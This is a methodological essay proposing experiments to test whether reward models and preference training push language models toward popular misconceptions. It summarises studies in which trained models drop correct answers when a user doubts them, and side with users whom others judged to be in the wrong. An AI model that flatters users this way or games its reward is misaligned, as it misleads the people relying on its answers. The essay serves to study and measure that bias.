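Public reward models can score any answer, so researchers can test whether they favour popular errors. For the question of how many people are alive, researchers could score "about 8 billion", "about 10 billion" and "about 6 billion". These answers are equally long and confident, and the two wrong ones are about equally far off. If a survey finds that more people believe 10 billion than 6 billion, and a reward model scores 10 billion higher than 6 billion, accuracy can't explain the difference.

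Suppose that on each of many such questions, 30% of people believe the true answer, 60% a popular error and 10% a rarer error. A reward model gives these answers average scores of 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4. If τ is the reward for truth and γ the reward for popularity, then

popular error − rarer error: 0.5γ = 1.0

true answer − popular error: τ − 0.3γ = 0.4

so γ = 2 and τ = 1. This reward model prefers the truth, and a researcher who scored only the true answer and the popular error would probably see nothing wrong. The rarer error reveals that popularity earns a reward as well.

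The claim gains support if popular errors score higher than rarer ones and the gap grows with the difference in the share of people who believe each one. It loses support if the gap is unrelated to that difference, or if it disappears when both errors are equally probable as text, because familiar wording would then be enough to explain the gap.

Longer answers are harder to match on everything except the feature being tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method called RATE, in which a language model rewrites an answer to change one feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any traces of rewriting would be in both. Researchers could use the same method to turn a true answer into the popular error and back.

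The source of the wrong answers may matter too. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, included wrong answers to its factual questions that models had given naturally and others that a model had been told to write. Reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers were natural, though the differences were small and scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Using myths that a model has produced without being told to would be safer.

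Having people judge the same pairs as the reward model can show whether it exaggerates what raters like. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often the reward model prefers the altered answer and how often its choice differs from the human majority's. Both figures are necessary because a reward model and a group of raters could each choose the popular error in half of the pairs and still disagree about every pair.

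This audit can't show where a reward model's preference came from. To find out, researchers could train two reward models on the same ratings but start them from different language models, as Christian and colleagues did to study values. If only one favours popular errors, the ratings alone can't explain that preference.

### Raising the optimisation pressure

A preference in a reward model matters only if it changes the language model's answers after training. Researchers can test this with best-of-N sampling, keeping the highest-scoring answer out of 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, or by training the model several times at different values of β. In both cases, they should separately record how often the model gives the true answer, the popular error and the rarer error.

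The invented scores above show why. Suppose the starting model gives the true answer half the time.

| Optimisation pressure | True answer | Popular error | Rarer error | Popular error as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| β = 1 | 67% | 27% | 7% | 80% |
| β = 3 | 84% | 15% | 0.5% | 97% |

A plot of accuracy would show only improvement, and even the popular error becomes less common. But the rarer error almost vanishes, so nearly all the remaining mistakes are ones that many people share. If the reward model scored answers only on truth, both errors would shrink at the same rate and the last column would stay at 60%. A rise in that column is evidence that popularity has an effect. A popular error that overtakes the true answer as pressure grows would support the more worrying version of the claim.

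Shapira and colleagues used this kind of test for agreement with users, predicting from the reward gap whether best-of-N would make it more or less common. Researchers could apply the same approach to neutral questions by measuring the reward gap between popular and rarer errors in one model's answers, predicting the direction of change, and running the sweep on another model.

A second sweep could rank answers by their probability under a base model instead of their reward-model score. If the same shift towards popular errors appears, raters' beliefs aren't needed to explain it.

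Best-of-N takes little compute, but it can only choose among answers the starting model already gives. Training also changes how the model writes. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models fine-tuned on people's preferences wrote longer answers, and people preferred longer answers. Controlling for length substantially reduced the fine-tuned models' advantage. If a sweep allows long answers, researchers could therefore mistake a shift toward longer answers for a shift toward popular beliefs. Limiting answers to a few words avoids this.

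### Following a model through its checkpoints

Open model families let researchers find the training stage at which a popular error becomes more common. Researchers would ask the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 base models the neutral questions, repeat them after SFT, DPO and RLVR, and use the regression described earlier to estimate the effect of believed share at each stage. If the claim is right, this effect should grow during DPO. If it is already present in the base model and doesn't grow, pretraining is the better explanation. Growth during SFT would be harder to interpret, because the example answers may come from models that people had already rated.

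The step from SFT to DPO is the easiest to measure because both versions of the model can answer the same prompt in the same format. A base model's answers depend much more on how researchers prompt it, so Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their main comparison of stages. When they tested base models separately, prompts with example metaphors about nature led to more comparisons to natural things such as mist, seeds and fog.

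Factual questions have the same problem. After three examples that each correct a myth, a base model will probably continue with another correction, whatever it would have written otherwise. A fairer procedure would:

- use examples on which popular belief is sometimes right and sometimes wrong
- put each question into several kinds of text, such as a quiz, an encyclopedia entry and a forum thread
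- give the later checkpoints exactly the same prompts, in addition to their usual chat format
- measure the probability of each short answer, so that a base model doesn't lose points for wandering off the subject

Suppose the base model assigns the 24-hour myth a probability of 10% when completing the encyclopedia entry and 60% when completing the forum thread. The model then has no single default, and whether later training increased the myth's probability depends on which figure is the baseline, so the results should include both.

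Even a clear jump at DPO is only moderate evidence about raters. The questions, answers and training method all change between stages, and in open models a language model often judges the answers. But since the developers of these families publish their training data, researchers could repeat the DPO stage without the pairs in which the preferred answer states a popular error. A comparison run would drop the same number of pairs at random. If the myth becomes less common only in the first run, the choices in those pairs helped cause the model to repeat it.

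### Training on different raters

The strongest design trains each copy of a model on ratings from a different group of people. As in the comparison from the first section, one group believes a misconception and another knows it is false. The design adds a third group, which gets time and sources to check the answers.

Hardly anyone believes every misconception, so hiring a group of believers would be difficult. It would be simpler to have everyone rate answers to all the questions, then sort the ratings by whether the rater believes the misconception each question covers. Someone who believes in the 24-hour wait but knows that antibiotics don't kill viruses would count as a believer on the first question and a non-believer on the second. Many people would then be in both groups, so differences in age, patience or taste in writing would matter less. Researchers should survey the raters' beliefs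 a few days beforehand, among unrelated questions, so that the survey doesn't give away the purpose.

Believers may still differ from non-believers in other ways. Researchers can control for this by telling a randomly chosen half of the believers the correct answer before they rate. They can also randomly choose who gets a reference page and ten minutes to read it. Any systematic difference in ratings between the groups must then come from the information.

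The trained models should answer reworded versions of the rated questions, to test whether the raters' beliefs show up in their default answers. They should also answer questions that nobody rated, to test whether they have learned a more general preference for popular answers.

If the model trained on believers' ratings repeats the myths more often than the one trained on non-believers' ratings, the claim has strong support. If the model trained on checked ratings repeats them least, developers also have a remedy. The claim would be in doubt if the pools chose different answers but the trained models had the same defaults. It would be in doubt even before training if believers and non-believers chose the same answers, perhaps because both picked the clearer one.

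Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* that training on ratings from different groups of people can produce different models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from a shared set of 1,761, most of them about gender. For each of seven kinds of model, they then used DPO to train separate versions on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives improved a score for emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points, and training on ratings from women rather than men improved a toxicity score by 3.4 percentage points.

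Nobody in that study rated factual accuracy. The study also suggests that grouping raters by demographics is a poor substitute for grouping them by belief, because raters within each demographic group agreed only weakly about toxicity (Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44). A pool of conservatives or of women would include people on both sides of most misconceptions.

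Equal numbers of ratings don't guarantee a fair comparison between pools of raters. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which compared a full pool of raters with more representative ones, warns that different data can change a model by different amounts even when the number of training steps is the same. One pool could therefore look more influential only because its ratings changed the model more. A useful check is to split the raters randomly into two pools, train a model on each, and measure how much the models differ without any difference in belief between the pools.

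### How many questions and raters

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. The believers' model gives the popular error as its default on 35% of test questions and the non-believers' model on 25%. Both models answer the same questions, so only the questions on which they differ are informative. Say that these make up 20% of the total, with the believers' model alone making the error on 15% and the other model alone on 5%. The number of questions needed is about

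n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·q/d² = 7.84 × 0.20/0.10² ≈ 157

where q is the share of questions on which the models differ and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

This assumes that repeating the training would give the same model, and it wouldn't. If the error rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a single run per pool has only about a 45% chance of detecting the difference. Adding questions alone can't fix that, but using five runs per pool and 250 questions raises the chance to about 85%.

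The ratings needn't be expensive. With four pairs of answers for each of 250 questions and five raters per pair, each pool supplies 5,000 ratings. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 raters in Britain and America at £9 an hour, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics, so finding enough people is feasible. At that rate, and assuming one minute per rating, the pools of believers and non-believers would cost £1,500 together. Raters who check the answers might need five minutes per rating, which would add £3,750. Platform fees and the survey of beliefs would be extra.

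### When users rate answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues call ratings author-coupled when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They conjecture that such ratings make models more sycophantic. They assume that users who have a misconception when they write a prompt still have it when they judge the answers, whereas independent raters often won't share it.

To test this, researchers could ask people to write questions in their own words and choose between two answers to each. Independent raters would choose between the same answers. The researchers would then train one copy of a model on the question writers' choices and another on the raters' choices. If the conjecture is right, the first copy will agree more often with false statements by new users. If the two copies agree equally often, the conjecture is wrong, at least for that group of users.

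Surveying the independent raters' beliefs would also help explain any difference. If raters who share an author's misconception make the same choice as the author, self-agreement is probably the cause. If authors favour agreement more than those raters do, the authors may simply enjoy support. The researchers should also include neutral questions, because self-agreement is the only one of these two motives that can affect the answers to them.

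Existing ratings give a rough preview. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote on answers from different models. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judge answers as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the answer that agreed more minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

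| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, and invalid | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

In the last row, real users favoured unearned agreement much more than crowdworkers did, as the conjecture would predict. The first row doesn't fit the conjecture, because crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more overall. The datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and kinds of people, so neither row isolates the effect of authorship. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded only exchanges in which the user made a claim, so the figures don't cover neutral questions.

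### Models aligned to political groups

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (August 2026) ran the closest existing experiment to a comparison of rater pools. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, they aligned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to 13 American groups, including Democrats and Republicans. They used prompting, SFT and DPO, which gave 156 combinations of model, group and method.

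Zhao and colleagues built Democratic and Republican preference data from opinion questions in Pew surveys, without asking members of either party to rate answers. A language model turned the questions into chat messages and wrote replies arguing for each option. In the Democratic data, the preferred reply argued for the option that most Democrats had chosen in the survey, and the rejected reply argued for another. Each party's data had 28,170 pairs on the same 939 questions.

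The models learned their own group's opinions. On questions where groups disagreed, a model trained with DPO gave its own group's most common answer 40.6% of the time, up from 29.1% before training. Models trained for other groups gave that answer 28.0% of the time, down from 29.1%. If training had only made generally popular opinions more likely, both figures should have risen.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on factual questions unrelated to the groups. In one test, the user hinted at a wrong answer or doubted the right one. In the other, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" These are the results after DPO.

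| Model | Accuracy lost to misleading hints (points): Democratic / Republican | Correct answers changed to wrong ones, % of questions: Democratic / Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 6.6 / 6.6 | 7.6 / 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 3.8 / 7.2 | 7.7 / 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4.0 / 5.4 | 18.5 / 25.3 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 3.1 / 3.7 | 6.4 / 7.5 |

On average, misleading hints lowered accuracy by 5.7 points in the Republican-aligned models and 4.3 points in the Democratic-aligned ones. The Republican-aligned models abandoned a correct answer on about 13% of questions, compared with 10% for the Democratic-aligned models. When the same pairs were used for SFT instead, the accuracy gap reversed. The Democratic-aligned models lost 11.2 points and the Republican-aligned ones 6.5, while both abandoned correct answers about equally often. These results therefore don't support the conclusion that Republican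 opinions make models more sycophantic.

Across all 13 groups, the differences in abandoned answers after DPO were larger than chance would explain, but the differences in accuracy lost to hints were not. Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once, and they acknowledge that something other than the groups' politics could have caused the differences, such as how strongly each group's members agreed with each other.

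The experiment measured how models respond to a user's opinion, so it doesn't show whether their defaults moved. However, every model also answered the first test's 1,002 questions, some of them from TruthfulQA, without a hint. Those answers are defaults, but the study's seven measures of sycophancy don't include their accuracy. Researchers could compare that accuracy across groups without any new training. If they also surveyed what share of people believe each answer to the TruthfulQA questions, they could see whether any group's model had moved towards popular errors. Any such shift would probably be small, because the training data contained opinions and no factual misconceptions.

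### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation makes different predictions. The "familiar wording" explanation is typicality bias, the "pretraining frequency" explanation is that models favour whatever their pretraining text repeated most, and the "accuracy" explanation is that ratings reward only truth.

| Experiment | Rater belief | Familiar wording | Pretraining frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
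| Matched answers | Popular errors outscore rarer ones | No gap when the answers are equally probable as text | A gap that depends on which language model the reward model started from | Truth scores highest and errors score alike |
| Pressure sweep | Popular errors make up more of the mistakes | The more typical error gains, whoever believes it | Common errors gain only if the reward model also inherited them | All errors shrink at the same rate |
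| Checkpoints | Effect of believed share grows at DPO | Effect of text probability grows at DPO | Popular errors are already common in the base model | True answers gain, popular or not |
| Rater pools | Believers' model repeats the error most | Pools produce the same default | Pools produce the same default | Every pool moves the model towards the truth |

Matched answers can rule out accuracy as the whole explanation, and they can also rule out familiar wording if the researchers match the answers' probabilities. But matched answers can't easily separate raters' beliefs from a preference that the reward model inherited. A pressure sweep has the same weakness, but it shows whether the preference would affect training. Comparing checkpoints separates what the language model learned in pretraining from what it learned later. Only comparing rater pools isolates raters' beliefs, because the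 text, wording and starting model are the same in every run.

More than one explanation can be true. If the model trained on believers' ratings repeats a myth on 35% of questions, the model trained on non-believers' ratings on 25%, and the starting model on 20%, the raters' belief explains the 10-point difference between the two trained models. The 5-point increase from training on non-believers' ratings must have another cause, such as familiar wording.

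### Small models and simulated raters

A university group would probably run these experiments on small open models and save memory by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Ali and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both did this. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) cautions that LoRA changes style more reliably than factual knowledge. In its experiments, training on a preference for concise answers made answers 60% shorter, but only about 40% of the preferences tested produced a significant improvement.

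A small experiment that finds no effect of raters' beliefs could therefore mean that the method was too weak to change the model's factual answers. Researchers can check by training another copy on labels from the answer key. If even that doesn't make the model more accurate on the rated questions, the null result isn't evidence that raters' beliefs have no effect.

Simulated raters cost even less, and changing them can change a model's behavior a lot. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues had a language model play the other people in a user's personal conflict, such as a colleague or a spouse, each of whom could veto an answer. Training on the results reduced how often the trained model sided with users whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, from 75.0% to 34.1%.

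Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed only the instructions to an automated judge. One version emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, and the other played them down. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a small Llama model trained with the first version agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

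Neither experiment shows how people's factual beliefs affect training. A researcher can instruct a simulated rater to treat the 24-hour wait as real, but the rater will apply that belief far more consistently than a person who half remembers it from television. The correct answer, if the model learned it in training, may also influence its choices. Simulated raters are best used to find faults in the design before anyone pays human raters.

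### What a laboratory could test

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model or score answers with its reward model. They can compare its answers before and after an update, but the company may have changed the training text, the ratings and the written instructions at once.

An AI lab already has the data for a much better test, because users who ask the same neutral question don't all get the same answer. Suppose most users who ask about missing persons are told to "report at once" and the rest are told to "wait 24 hours". Users get one answer or the other by chance, much as they would in a designed experiment, so the lab can compare the share of each group that pressed thumbs-up without deliberately giving anyone a false answer.

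If 5% of users approve of the myth and 4% approve of the correct answer, about 6,700 conversations with each answer would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company should count everyone who saw the answer, not just those who rated it, because people who rate answers aren't typical users. It should also compare answers of similar length and confidence, since those qualities could affect approval even when users are assigned answers at random.

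To test the author-coupling conjecture on real users, the laboratory could then send the same conversations to independent raters and give some of them sources to check. Finally, it could train one copy of a model with the thumbs-up data and one without, and ask both the neutral questions. It could publish the difference in how often the two copies repeat popular errors without disclosing anything else about how it trains its models.
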